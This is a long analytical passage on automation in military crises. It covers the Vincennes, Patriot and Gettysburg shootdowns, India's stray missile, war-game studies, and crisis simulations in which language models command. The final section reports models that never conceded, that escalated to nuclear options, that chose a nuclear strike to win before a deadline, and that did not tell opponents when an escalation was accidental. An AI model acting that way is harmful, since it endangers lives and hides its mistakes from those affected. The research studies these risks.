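John Hawley, a US Army psychologist, had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years when he wrote *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). One of Patriot's engineers told him that they had adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, almost anything Safeguard detected at that height would have been a target. Patriot operates in lower airspace full of friendly aircraft, yet its automatic mode gives operators few chances to influence what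 it does. The Army at first told crews not to use the mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage each step, and after crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds in 1991, the Army came to rely on it.

### Iran Air flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the American warship Vincennes and a smaller American ship were fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. During the battle, an Iran Air Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. Seven minutes later, the Vincennes shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

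The ship's computers had recorded the track and many of the buttons the crew pressed, so Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, could compare the data with what the crew had reported.

| | What Aegis recorded | What crew members reported |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder | Mode III throughout | Mode II, with a code they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Height at launch | 12,950 feet and climbing | About 7,800 feet and descending |
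| Speed at launch | 385 knots | 445 knots |

The F-14 report came from an operator with a separate IFF display. Its listening range did not follow the airliner automatically. The operator left it on Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds, and it probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground there. A sailor then looked for the flight in the published timetable but did not find it. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes that failure partly to the dark control room, a time-zone difference and the flight's late departure.

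In the last half minute, another crew member repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending. Navy medical experts thought stress had led him to distort the data to fit the attack he expected. Fogarty also considered a simpler explanation, that the crew member had called out the shrinking distance and others had mistaken it for altitude. The ship's large screens could not display altitude, and the officer advising Captain Will Rogers did not check it on his own console.

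Rogers had permission to fire when the aircraft came within 20 nautical miles, but held back. One officer had called out that it might be a commercial flight. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, judged that the aircraft was no threat. Rogers turned the firing key when it was about ten miles away.

Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of information. This is strong evidence for trusting the machine over its crew. General George Crist, Fogarty's superior, thought the false report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, because even with accurate data Rogers would have faced an unidentified aircraft that had come from a military airfield, was heading for the ship and was ignoring warnings.

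An automatic Aegis would not have shot down the airliner if its rule had been to fire only on aircraft diving towards the ship, but it would have done so if the rule had been to fire on any assumed enemy that ignored warnings and came within ten miles. The second rule would have covered the airliner because a standing order told American ships to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". Crist had the order corrected afterwards.

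That wariness followed an accident in May 1987, when an Iraqi jet mistakenly hit the frigate USS Stark and killed 37 sailors. The United States then revised its limits on the use of force, making it clear to its captains that they did not have to wait for someone to shoot at them. The revised limits helped to shape the next accident.

Aegis followed its settings and its crew's commands, and Fogarty judged the shot "within the parameters" of the rules of engagement. The Iranian boats had fired on an American helicopter, but the airliner was not attacking anyone. The ship shot it down, and no limit or person on board prevented this. Because Rogers made the decision, the case is better evidence about people misreading a machine than about a machine acting alone.

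### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

Patriot's computer played a larger part in two shootdowns during the invasion of Iraq. On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The symbol on the crew's screen showed a missile coming straight at the battery. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

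The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists eight contributory factors. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that its crew could not see. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used, and its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad, covering missiles from around the world instead of the few that Iraq might have. If the battery's crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's path changed.

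This case is very close to the clearest kind of evidence against the claim. The computer applied its criteria and the crew complied with the rules for self-defence, yet they destroyed an aircraft that was not attacking. A tighter parameter might have prevented this, but the people who wrote the criteria had not foreseen that an ordinary landing approach could satisfy them.

Commanders responded by telling batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so the computer could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. Hawley says the commanders apparently wanted a second look before each shot.

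The new limit failed on 2 April when, by Hawley's account, radar interference created a false ballistic-missile track and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer meant only to prepare the launchers, but either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. Its missile, searching for a target that did not exist, hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

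The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives a different account, based on a US Central Command summary. Two batteries and the command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, and each one's report made the others more confident. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley considers the order to ready the launchers "tantamount to an order to engage", so the two accounts may describe the same order, but they differ on whether the officer meant to fire.

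The difference between the two accounts affects the answer to the first of the four questions. In Hawley's account, Patriot stayed within its limits, and a person removed the last one without realising what would follow. In Central Command's account, people chose to fire at what they believed was a missile. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that soldiers broke standard launch procedures, though the published summary did not say which. Both accounts give the same answers to the next two questions, since the F/A-18 was not attacking and force was used against it.

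Agreement between the batteries also gave less assurance than it seemed to, because the same interference may have misled both. If it did, this was another common-cause failure, like the one in 1979 when the American command posts saw identical screens.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused damage or deaths. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over the same 30 days, so the two mistaken shootdowns amounted to about one for every 20,000 sorties. But Patriot crews engaged only 11 targets, so about 18% of their engagements were against friendly aircraft, the same base-rate effect as in nuclear warning.

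After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. No Patriots were launched again in that war. The restriction made another accident much less likely, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get approval. Hawley considers it lucky that Iraq fired no more of them.

People inside the Army had foreseen the danger. In a 1992 working paper, Hawley had warned against relying on the automatic mode, and an investigator later told him the paper had predicted everything that went wrong. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) reports that the system had positively identified too few aircraft in earlier exercises. Such warnings do not help if they never reach the people who set the limits.

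In a third incident, a Patriot battery's radar locked on to an American F-16 south of Najaf, and the pilot disabled the battery with a radar-seeking missile. No soldiers were hurt. In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon official, said that the pilot may have mistaken the battery for an Iraqi one and had done the right thing. The battery had not yet fired, so the first shot came from a person responding to a machine's radar lock. The exchange ended there because the battery could no longer fire.

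### The Gettysburg and the stray Indian missile

More than three decades after the Vincennes, another Aegis cruiser made a similar mistake. In December 2024, while Houthi forces in Yemen were firing drones and missiles at an American carrier group in the Red Sea, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 that was returning to the carrier and narrowly missed a second. The cruiser's crew had identified the first jet as a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Both people in the jet ejected and survived.

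The cruiser's commander approved the shot, so the computer did not fire on its own. The incident is most useful as evidence about the conditions in which crews use these systems. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the Navy called the loss preventable despite the pressure of combat. A real attack that night made a false identification more believable.

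In March 2022, India accidentally launched an unarmed BrahMos supersonic cruise missile into Pakistan. It came down near the town of Mian Channu, damaging property but killing nobody. India said nothing publicly for two days, then blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance and expressed regret. It later dismissed three air force officers for departing from standard procedures.

The incident shows how a nuclear-armed rival responded to an unexplained missile in peacetime. It does not show whether a system can cause trouble while obeying its limits, because nobody had delegated the decision to launch. Pakistan's air force tracked the missile but did not retaliate. Bloomberg reported that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile at India, then held back because its first assessment suggested something was wrong. If that report is correct, human judgement prevented a second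 launch. The missile's lack of a warhead and the place where it fell also helped.

### Why none of them started a war

None of these accidents started a war, which is some evidence for the claim, but most of them could not have started one. The Tornado, both F/A-18s and the Patriot battery near Najaf were hit by their own side, and allies have other ways to settle such matters. After the loss of the Tornado, a British commander expressed sadness and promised to carry on, while an American general said the coalition had to continue without a pause (PBS 2003).

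Most of the victims were friendly because most nearby aircraft were friendly. In 2003, coalition sorties outnumbered the Iraqi missiles by more than 4,000 to one. An armed vessel patrolling a disputed strait in peacetime would encounter many more of other countries' ships and aircraft, so a larger share of its mistaken attacks would hit them.

The informative cases are Flight 655, the Indian missile and the Iraqi attack on the Stark, although a pilot carried out the attack on the Stark. In all three, the victim's government could have retaliated but chose not to.

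Iran had reasons for restraint that had little to do with how the accident happened. It had been at war with Iraq for nearly eight years, and in April 1988 American forces had sunk or badly damaged three of its warships. About two weeks after the shootdown, it accepted a ceasefire with Iraq. Earlier fighting had made the Vincennes's crew more likely to expect an attack, but Iran had also learned from it how much damage a wider war with the United States would do. A stronger or more confident government might have responded differently.

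Iranian fighters took off from Bandar Abbas less than half an hour after the airliner fell, and later circled the wreckage. The fighters and the American ships did not attack each other. A system with orders to engage every Iranian military aircraft that came close might have started a second battle during the search for survivors.

These cases give mixed support to the common idea that prompt explanations keep accidents from escalating. Iraq apologised quickly for the attack on the Stark, which probably helped. India waited two days to give an explanation. The United States admitted the same day that it had shot down the airliner, but Crowe's first account was badly wrong. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe said the plane had been diving and had left its normal air corridor, when it had actually been climbing inside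 the corridor.

Automation could have helped here, because good records let a government explain a mistake quickly if it is willing to. Navy analysts had extracted the plane's correct height from the ship's tapes by 8 July, but the Pentagon did not publish its corrected account until 19 August. Even then, President Reagan's spokesman blamed the tragedy on the war between Iran and Iraq, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*.

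None of the three victims responded automatically. An airliner carries no weapons, and the Indian missile provoked no return fire. The Stark had an automatic gun that could shoot down incoming missiles, but its crew had left it on standby. If it had been on, it might have saved some of the 37 sailors who died without endangering the Iraqi pilot, because it fired only at objects that came close to the ship. So the lack of an automatic response was not always safer in these accidents.

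### Do wars ever begin by accident?

Many historians would expect accidents like these to end without war. In *The Causes of War* (1973), the historian Geoffrey Blainey examined wars since 1700 and concluded that none was accidental, although their length and bloodshed often surprised the people who began them. Blainey argued that wars begin when two governments disagree about their relative strength and each expects to gain more by fighting than by giving way. Leaders who want peace can treat an incident as a mistake, and a war that leaders want rarely depends on any one incident.

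Evan Luard reached a similar conclusion in *War in International Society* (1986), a survey going back to 1400. The First World War is the usual counterexample, because people often say its mobilisation timetables ran out of control. Marc Trachtenberg disputed this in *History and Strategy* (1991), arguing that the leaders of 1914 knew mobilisation would probably mean war and ordered it anyway.

These historians make a stronger version of the claim, that a machine acting within its limits may start a fight but only governments can turn it into a war. War takes a long series of orders to mobilise, supply and keep attacking, and leaders can stop at many points. Iran, Pakistan and, after the attack on the Stark, the United States all showed restraint, which fits this view.

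The claim that wars do not start by accident can become true by definition. If any later decision by a leader makes a war deliberate, no accident could ever count as its cause. In 1898, the American battleship Maine exploded in Havana harbour. A US Navy court blamed a mine, and the United States was at war with Spain within about ten weeks of the explosion. A Navy study published in 1976 found that a fire inside the ship was the more likely cause. American leaders chose war, and they were already in conflict with Spain over Cuba. But if the explosion was an accident and they would not have chosen war without it, an accident helped to cause the war.

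The other reply is that in past accidents, a person decided how to respond. Pakistani officers could ask why India would fire one missile at empty countryside. The F-16 pilot near Najaf had only seconds, and fired. A human on the other side helps mainly when there is time to find out what happened, and an automatic response removes that time.

Blainey's defenders could answer that even two automated fleets would eventually run out of targets or ammunition, and governments would then decide whether to continue. That is plausible if the governments have lost only a few unmanned vessels. It is less reassuring if the exchange has killed hundreds of people or hit a military base, because both governments would then be deciding in a situation that neither intended to create.

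The Indian missile spent less than four minutes over Pakistan. An automatic defence authorised to strike the launch site could have hit Indian soil while the missile was still in the air. India's leaders would then have had to decide how to respond to an attack that, as far as they knew, Pakistan had started.

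## War games and experiments with human players

There is no public record of two navies' automated fleets exchanging fire, so researchers ask people to act out such a crisis. In a war game, players play governments or commanders and make decisions as a scenario develops. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), the game designer Yuna Wong recalls Thomas Schelling, a Nobel laureate who also worked on war games, saying that even intelligent people cannot list the things that have not occurred to them. An officer who sets limits for a machine has the same problem, and a game may reveal a situation that the limits do not cover.

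A game can show that a path to war exists and record the reasons players give for each step, but it can't show how often real crises would take that path. A scenario that escalates in a single run might escalate nine times in ten or one time in ten if repeated. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) suggests that players may also be bolder than real officials because they know that nobody will die and that the game clock is running fast. War on the Rocks points out that a game played only once or twice is worth studying as much for how players reach their decisions as for the decisions themselves.

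### One game in East Asia

The best-known war game about machine speed comes from *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report by Wong and eight colleagues for RAND, an American research organisation. The report's findings about escalation are based on this game alone. In the scenario, Japan, South Korea and the United States were trying to contain a dominant China, and all four countries had AI and autonomous weapons.

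China left many battlefield decisions to AI but still relied heavily on crewed ships and submarines. The United States and Japan mostly did the reverse, with people making the decisions and unmanned systems doing much of the work. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese foundation, describes the main moves:

1. China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States launched a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's central AI system for advising commanders. This had little effect, because the carrier was not very modern.
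2. Japan and the United States held large exercises around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. They set their ships' missile defences to fully autonomous. China only watched.
3. China's AI directed a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The American players saw no point in this, and the blockade failed.
4. China began unrestricted submarine warfare and used AI and ship-based drones to keep Japanese civilian ships in port. An unmanned Japanese cargo ship sank.
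5. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down their unmanned aircraft.
6. Japan and the United States decided that China had gone too far and sank a crewed Chinese submarine. These were the first deaths.
7. China fired missiles at the Japanese and American fleets around the islands, causing damage and casualties. The fleets withdrew out of range, and China declared victory.

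The game ended there, but the American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers next. Wong and her colleagues had wondered beforehand whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring. The sinking of the submarine showed them otherwise, and Wong said "it was a different game after that."

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation, and Wong said the machines escalated in ways that people did not expect and could not manage. But it is hard to see where speed caused escalation in the Foundation's account. The AI's blockade used one destroyer and was slow. The side that kept people in charge chose both the American cyberattack and the sinking of the submarine, and the sinking was the turning point. The Foundation mostly blames two other things: nobody understood what the AI meant by its tiny blockade, and attacking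 an unmanned target seemed a small step.

Speed could have mattered most in the missile exchange. That exchange may come from the RAND game that Wood cites, in which systems answered a demonstration strike automatically. If so, the two accounts disagree, because the Foundation describes China's missile attack as full-scale retaliation, not a demonstration.

RAND also compared the two sides' mixtures of people and machines. According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, RAND judged escalation extremely likely when machines make the decisions and people are in harm's way. It judged escalation less likely, and mistakes less harmful, when those roles are reversed. That is plausible, but the game can't separate the effect of China's machines from that of its aims. The Chinese players had set out to dominate the region and might have ordered a blockade without any advice from AI.

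The safer arrangement also had a disadvantage, because Japan and the United States spent most of the game reacting while China chose when to escalate. A government that noticed this might well give its own machines more authority.

### Autonomy settings as signals

Players in RAND's game changed their systems' autonomy settings to show resolve, much as a driver in a game of chicken might throw the steering wheel out of the window to convince the other driver to swerve. In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, the journalist Keating (2026) describes how Michael Horowitz applied this logic to the Cuban missile crisis in a 2019 paper. In this hypothetical, President Kennedy would have programmed the ships blockading Cuba to fire on any Soviet vessel that tried to get through. Soviet leaders who believed this might have been more likely to turn their ships back, but Kennedy would have had to trust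 the system to handle every ambiguous encounter.

RAND's game gives little evidence that such signals work. In the game, China did nothing after watching the exercise with fully autonomous missile defences, perhaps because the signal deterred it or because it had no plan to attack. RAND also suggests that crewed forces may deter better than unmanned ones, although an ally may not see a switch to unmanned forces as a weaker commitment to defend it.

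RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding human signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis. A captain who receives an apology over the radio can decide to hold fire, but an unmanned vessel ordered to return fire would still do so unless someone had written a rule for apologies.

### Losing a drone or losing a crew

Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, ran seven games and varied one thing between them. The 28 players all had military experience, and half knew about air defence or drone operations. Lin-Greenberg randomly assigned them to teams of three to five. Each team acted as an American military planning cell and had 30 minutes to write a response for a senior commander.

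In the scenario, the fictional state of Katunia shoots down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring US ally, and the wreckage falls in Katunia. Lin-Greenberg told four teams that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and the other three that it was an MC-12 plane whose crew of four had died.

| What the teams proposed or discussed | Drone lost (4 teams) | Crew killed (3 teams) |
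|---|---|---|
| Military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| An operation to recover wreckage or remains | 1, "if easy" | 2 |
| Weakening Katunia's forces | 0 | 3 |
| Fear that retaliation would cause unwanted escalation | 4 | 2 |
| Fear of looking weak | 3 | 2 |

The difference is unlikely to be luck, even with only seven teams. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams would have proposed strikes anyway, random assignment would put all three in the group that lost a crew only 1 time in 35. The size of the effect is much less certain. Even if half of all such teams would propose strikes after losing a drone, all four teams in that group would hold back about 1 time in 16.

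Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American military officers, who chose among five responses ranging from no action to an airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft. This held even when the pilot had been rescued, so deaths alone do not explain the difference.

The discussions suggest two reasons for restraint. The first is that losing a machine causes little anger. Players on the drone teams joked, and one suggested sending Katunia a bill, whereas an Army colonel on a team that had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off." The second is that players judged a drone not worth the risk. One team agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." A government can also keep quiet about a missing drone much more easily than about dead or captured airmen, which makes it easier not to respond.

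Real incidents show the same pattern. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. When Iran downed an American drone worth $130 million in 2019, President Trump stressed that nobody had been in it, and the United States answered with a cyberattack. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the games because much else can differ between real incidents.

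This supports part of the claim that acting within human-set parameters prevents escalation. If two unmanned fleets fight and lose only machines, as in Deeks's underwater scenario, both governments may be able to stop there. But Lin-Greenberg expects repeated losses to bring harsher responses. In RAND's game, Japan and the United States tolerated the loss of a cargo ship, then sank a crewed submarine after losing unmanned aircraft.

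Restraint can also encourage attacks. In another of Lin-Greenberg's games, players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drone when they expected little retaliation. Governments are also more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft into disputes, according to MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*. In a hypothetical case where retaliation became half as likely after each incident but incidents became three times as common, total retaliation would rise by 50%. The games measure only how people respond once an aircraft is down.

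The rules for these incidents are also unsettled. CNA's *Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics* gives the example of an American underwater drone that China seized in 2016. China called the drone a hazard to navigation, and the United States called the seizure unlawful. CNA thinks such disagreements make inadvertent escalation more likely, because neither side knows what the other will treat as serious.

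### When the machine does the killing

Restraint over a lost drone depends on the loss being a machine rather than people. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Algorithms and Influence Artificial Intelligence and Crisis Decision-Making*, asked American national security experts about the reverse case, in which a rival's weapon accidentally kills American troops. The experts thought the accident deserved retaliation more if the weapon used AI than if only human operators were involved.

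This makes past accidents with automated defences less reassuring. Iran did not retaliate for Flight 655, nor the United States for the attack on the Stark, but a person had decided to fire in both cases. If governments think like these experts, they may be less forgiving when an AI weapon makes the same mistake.

One possible explanation is that an operator's mistake looks like one person's lapse, whereas sending out an unreliable machine looks like a government's choice. If so, the government would gain little by saying that the machine had stayed within its limits, since the government had chosen them. A survey can't show whether the experts would still favour retaliation if they had to order it and live with the consequences.

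The experts in the same study were less likely to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had. If leaders share this reluctance, a false warning from an AI system may be less dangerous than the same warning from a trusted analyst, but leaders might also be slower to believe a true one.

The risk of escalation in the disputed strait therefore depends heavily on which vessel is sunk. If the foreign cutter sinks the uncrewed patrol vessel, no sailor dies and the officer's government can let the incident pass. If the patrol vessel sinks the cutter, the other government has lost a crew to a machine, which combines the two conditions that made the experts and players most ready to retaliate.

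### What players are willing to delegate

In a war game in autumn 2025, the Hoover Institution at Stanford University asked players how much authority to give a machine. It ran the game in Washington for political staffers from both parties and China specialists, and Keating took part. Participants played senior Chinese generals advising President Xi Jinping during a crisis over Taiwan. A naval commander asked to switch on a new AI hub that could coordinate the defences of every Chinese ship in the region and fire in response to threats. The hub had reached 95% accuracy in tests but had never been used in combat.

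Every group kept a person in the loop, even as the crisis grew worse. Next in the script, the hub malfunctioned and fired on an American ship, killing some of the people on board. American politicians demanded revenge, and the United States moved closer to an alliance with Taiwan.

The organisers wrote the malfunction into the story, so the game doesn't show how likely one is. The hub also broke its limits by firing without the required approval, so the episode isn't evidence against a claim about machines that stay within their limits. The game's actual result is the players' caution, which fits Horowitz's suggestion that the risks of AI may make leaders more careful about using it.

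The caution was sensible, because the chance of an error grows with the number of decisions. If each of 20 independent decisions has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.95^20, or about 36%. But players in a conference room risk little by waiting, since no real missile is on its way. In RAND's game, the American and Japanese players did set their missile defences to fully autonomous, perhaps to send a signal or because such defences need to be fast.

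The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, ran another game with the Hoover Institution to study encounters between unmanned systems and Chinese forces. According to Breaking Defense, the experts who played concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for drones and unmanned vessels even if China refused or cheated. This was an informed judgement, and the game did not measure how much such rules would help. Their conclusion is consistent with the arithmetic of the interaction gain, which one side can lower alone.

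### Thirty minutes to decide

Players in Lin-Greenberg's games showed restraint partly because they had time to talk. One drone team considered everything from ending the flights to a large-scale invasion of Katunia. It thought a strike on the missile site was realistic but chose a show of force. On another team, someone asked whether they should escalate to deter, and an Army officer argued that they should keep control of the escalation instead.

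If the United States had replaced these teams with an automatic system under a standing order to destroy any site that shot down an American aircraft, the system would have struck in all seven games, including the four in which people chose not to. The strikes would not have resulted from a false alarm or malfunction, since Katunia really had fired. The loss of a drone would still have caused little anger, but the system would have struck before anyone could decide not to retaliate.

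A defender of the claim could write a better order, such as to strike only if the aircraft had a crew. An air force knows which of its own aircraft carry people, so the order would not depend on uncertain sensor data, and it would have matched the teams' choice between striking and holding back every time. This is a good case for careful parameters, but a rival that discovered the rule could shoot down drones without fear of a strike until the government lost patience and changed it.

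The order would also have to specify what to strike, and the three teams that lost a crew each gave a different answer. One chose military hangars, hoping to avoid casualties. Another planned to hit any forces that got in the way of recovering the bodies. On the third team, an Air Force officer wanted to position forces first and strike only if Katunia's behaviour did not change, while an Army officer wanted to destroy a whole company of missile sites or a command centre. They settled on a single missile site.

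## Crisis simulations with language models in command

Since 2024, researchers have also run crisis simulations in which large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, replace the human players. In most of these simulations, a model can choose only from a list of actions that the researchers wrote beforehand. The list is a human-set parameter, so these simulations test whether a model escalates while staying within such limits.

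Most of the lists include nuclear strikes, so they are very loose limits. But the simulations test how a system chooses among many permitted replies, which Deeks's underwater vehicles could not do. Each vehicle had one fixed reply to each event, so its designer could know in advance what it would do. Whoever writes the list for a language model has to guess which replies it will choose.

### Eight nations and 27 actions

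Much of the later work builds on a study by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. In each simulation, one language model played all eight nations of an invented world for 14 simulated days, and a separate model described the consequences of their actions. The nations chose from 27 actions, from peace talks to a nuclear attack. Each simulation began with a calm world, an invasion or a cyberattack. The team tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama-2 Chat and GPT-4-Base.

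All five models escalated at first, often suddenly and in ways the researchers could not predict. Violent and nuclear choices were rare, but most models made some. GPT-4-Base escalated the most. It was the only model not trained on people's ratings of its answers, which suggests that such training restrains escalation somewhat.

The team scored actions from −2 for steps towards peace to 60 for a nuclear attack. One nuclear attack therefore cancels out 30 peaceful steps, and a few rare events can dominate an average score.

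A model's score also means little without a human score to compare it with. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) put national-security experts and language models through the same simulated crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted when details of the scenario changed. Neither of the two large studies from 2026 includes such a human comparison.

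### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had models play rival leaders in a nuclear crisis loosely based on the early Cold War. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair met six times and each model played itself once, which made 21 games and 329 turns. A turn went as follows:

1. Each model wrote an assessment of the crisis, its opponent and itself.
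2. It forecast the opponent's next action.
3. It announced what it intended to do, then privately chose an action from 30 options. The two did not have to match.
4. The program revealed both actions at once and shifted territory towards the side that had acted more forcefully, in proportion to the gap. A lead of five points won the game.

The options included a return to pre-crisis positions and eight concessions, up to complete surrender. Eleven more ranged from diplomatic protests to all-out conventional war. The last ten were nuclear, from an announcement that nuclear weapons were "under consideration" to an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. The models received descriptions of the options but not the numbers that ranked them.

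The models were allowed to back down, but none chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing. The mildest action any model took was returning to pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9% of choices. When one side took a nuclear-level action (a threat or a strike), the other de-escalated on the next turn only 25% of the time.

The scoring rewarded escalation. The more forceful side gained territory, and a threat against enemy cities earned full points only if either side had already used a nuclear weapon. The models may have been responding sensibly to these incentives.

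The most widely spread result was that 95% of the games involved nuclear weapons. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies the figure to threats in its title, but quotes Payne applying it to tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes on military targets. Payne's paper gives 95% for both. It also counts every action ranked at or above a tactical strike as nuclear use, and it ranks a threat to destroy cities above a strike on troops, so the figure for use may include models that only made the threat.

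A critic on the forum LessWrong, in *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, noted that even the most aggressive model chose actions at this level no more than 11% of the time. The two percentages are compatible because an average game contained about 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 10% chance of being a nuclear strike, 96% of games would include at least one strike.

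For a government that delegates a whole crisis, the chance of a strike over the whole game matters more than the chance at each decision, because even one strike would be a disaster. The same arithmetic also supports strict time limits, which reduce the number of decisions the model makes. If people took back control after three decisions, a 10% chance of a strike at each would lead to a strike in 27% of crises instead of 96%, though 27% is still far too high for nuclear weapons.

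### Actions that went further than intended

Payne's program sometimes replaced a model's choice with a harsher one, to represent miscommunication, unauthorised action or technical failure. This could happen only once a model's action had reached the nuclear part of the list. The chance was 5%, 10% or 15%, depending on the assessed risk of miscalculation, and the replacement was one to three steps higher on the list. The affected model was told that the change was an accident, but its opponent was shown only the harsher action. There were 46 accidents, spread across 18 of the 21 games.

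Accidents caused two of the three full-scale nuclear wars. In one game GPT-5.2 chose a final warning, and in another it chose a campaign of tactical strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets". The program turned both into attacks on the enemy's capital and population centres. Gemini chose the third war deliberately, on the fourth turn of a game.

The critic on LessWrong objects that these accidents could only escalate the crisis and that Payne's totals for each model include them. Both objections are sound, because a real malfunction can also stop a weapon from firing, and assessing what GPT-5.2 does within its limits requires separating its choices from the program's. The two accidental wars do not count against the claim under the first of the four questions set out at the start, because the model did not select the final action.

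In the other accidents, which are more relevant here, no model told its opponent that the step had been unintended, although the program prompted it to consider doing so. Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate aggression. India, by contrast, did explain its stray missile to Pakistan, though it took two days. Permitting a system to explain an accident therefore does not ensure that it will.

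### What a deadline changed

Nine of Payne's games had no deadline except a maximum of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever was ahead at the deadline won. GPT-5.2's behaviour changed more between the two types of game than the other models' behaviour did.

| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Games won against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Median peak, on a scale where a tactical strike is 450 and all-out nuclear war is 1,000 | 175 | 900 |
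| Share of games in which it reached at least 450 | 17% | 100% |

GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits. It wrote in its reasoning that there was "no future turn to recover", and it chose a tactical nuclear strike and won.

Time limits are among the most common parameters, and people usually add them to make a system safer. Payne's deadlines marked the moment of victory or defeat, whereas the patrol vessel's 72-hour limit only ends its authority to act. But if the vessel also had a goal to achieve before it shut down, and software that could plan towards it, the limit could encourage a last-minute attack. A designer could avoid this by not giving the system a goal that depends on a deadline.

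Payne acknowledges that the effects of the deadlines cannot be fully separated from those of the accompanying stories. The scenarios with deadlines were also more alarming. In one, both players were told that the side that struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Another included the statement that "all options must be considered". A model that escalated in these scenarios may have been following such hints. The games also ended at the deadline, so no model had to deal with the aftermath of a strike on the final turn.

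The opponent mattered as well. Payne ran one scenario, a test of whether a leader would stand by allies, with different pairs of models:

| Players | Length | Most forceful action |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and Gemini | 16 turns | Nuclear threat against cities |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude | 19 turns | Nuclear attack on a military base in the enemy's homeland |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | 40 turns | Announcement that nuclear weapons were under consideration |

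In the last game, two systems had permission to destroy each other and went 40 turns without a nuclear strike, which is some of the best evidence in the tournament for the claim. But the list was the same in all three games, so the restraint came from the model. GPT-5.2's restraint also did not make Claude restrained. Each game was played only once, so a repeat might turn out differently.

### Asking the same question five times

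*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the largest study in this field, uses single questions instead of long games. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, which the team turned into 9,514 questions by changing the country that the model advised and adding sentences to the text. Eight models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3) each answered every question five times, giving about 380,000 answers in total.

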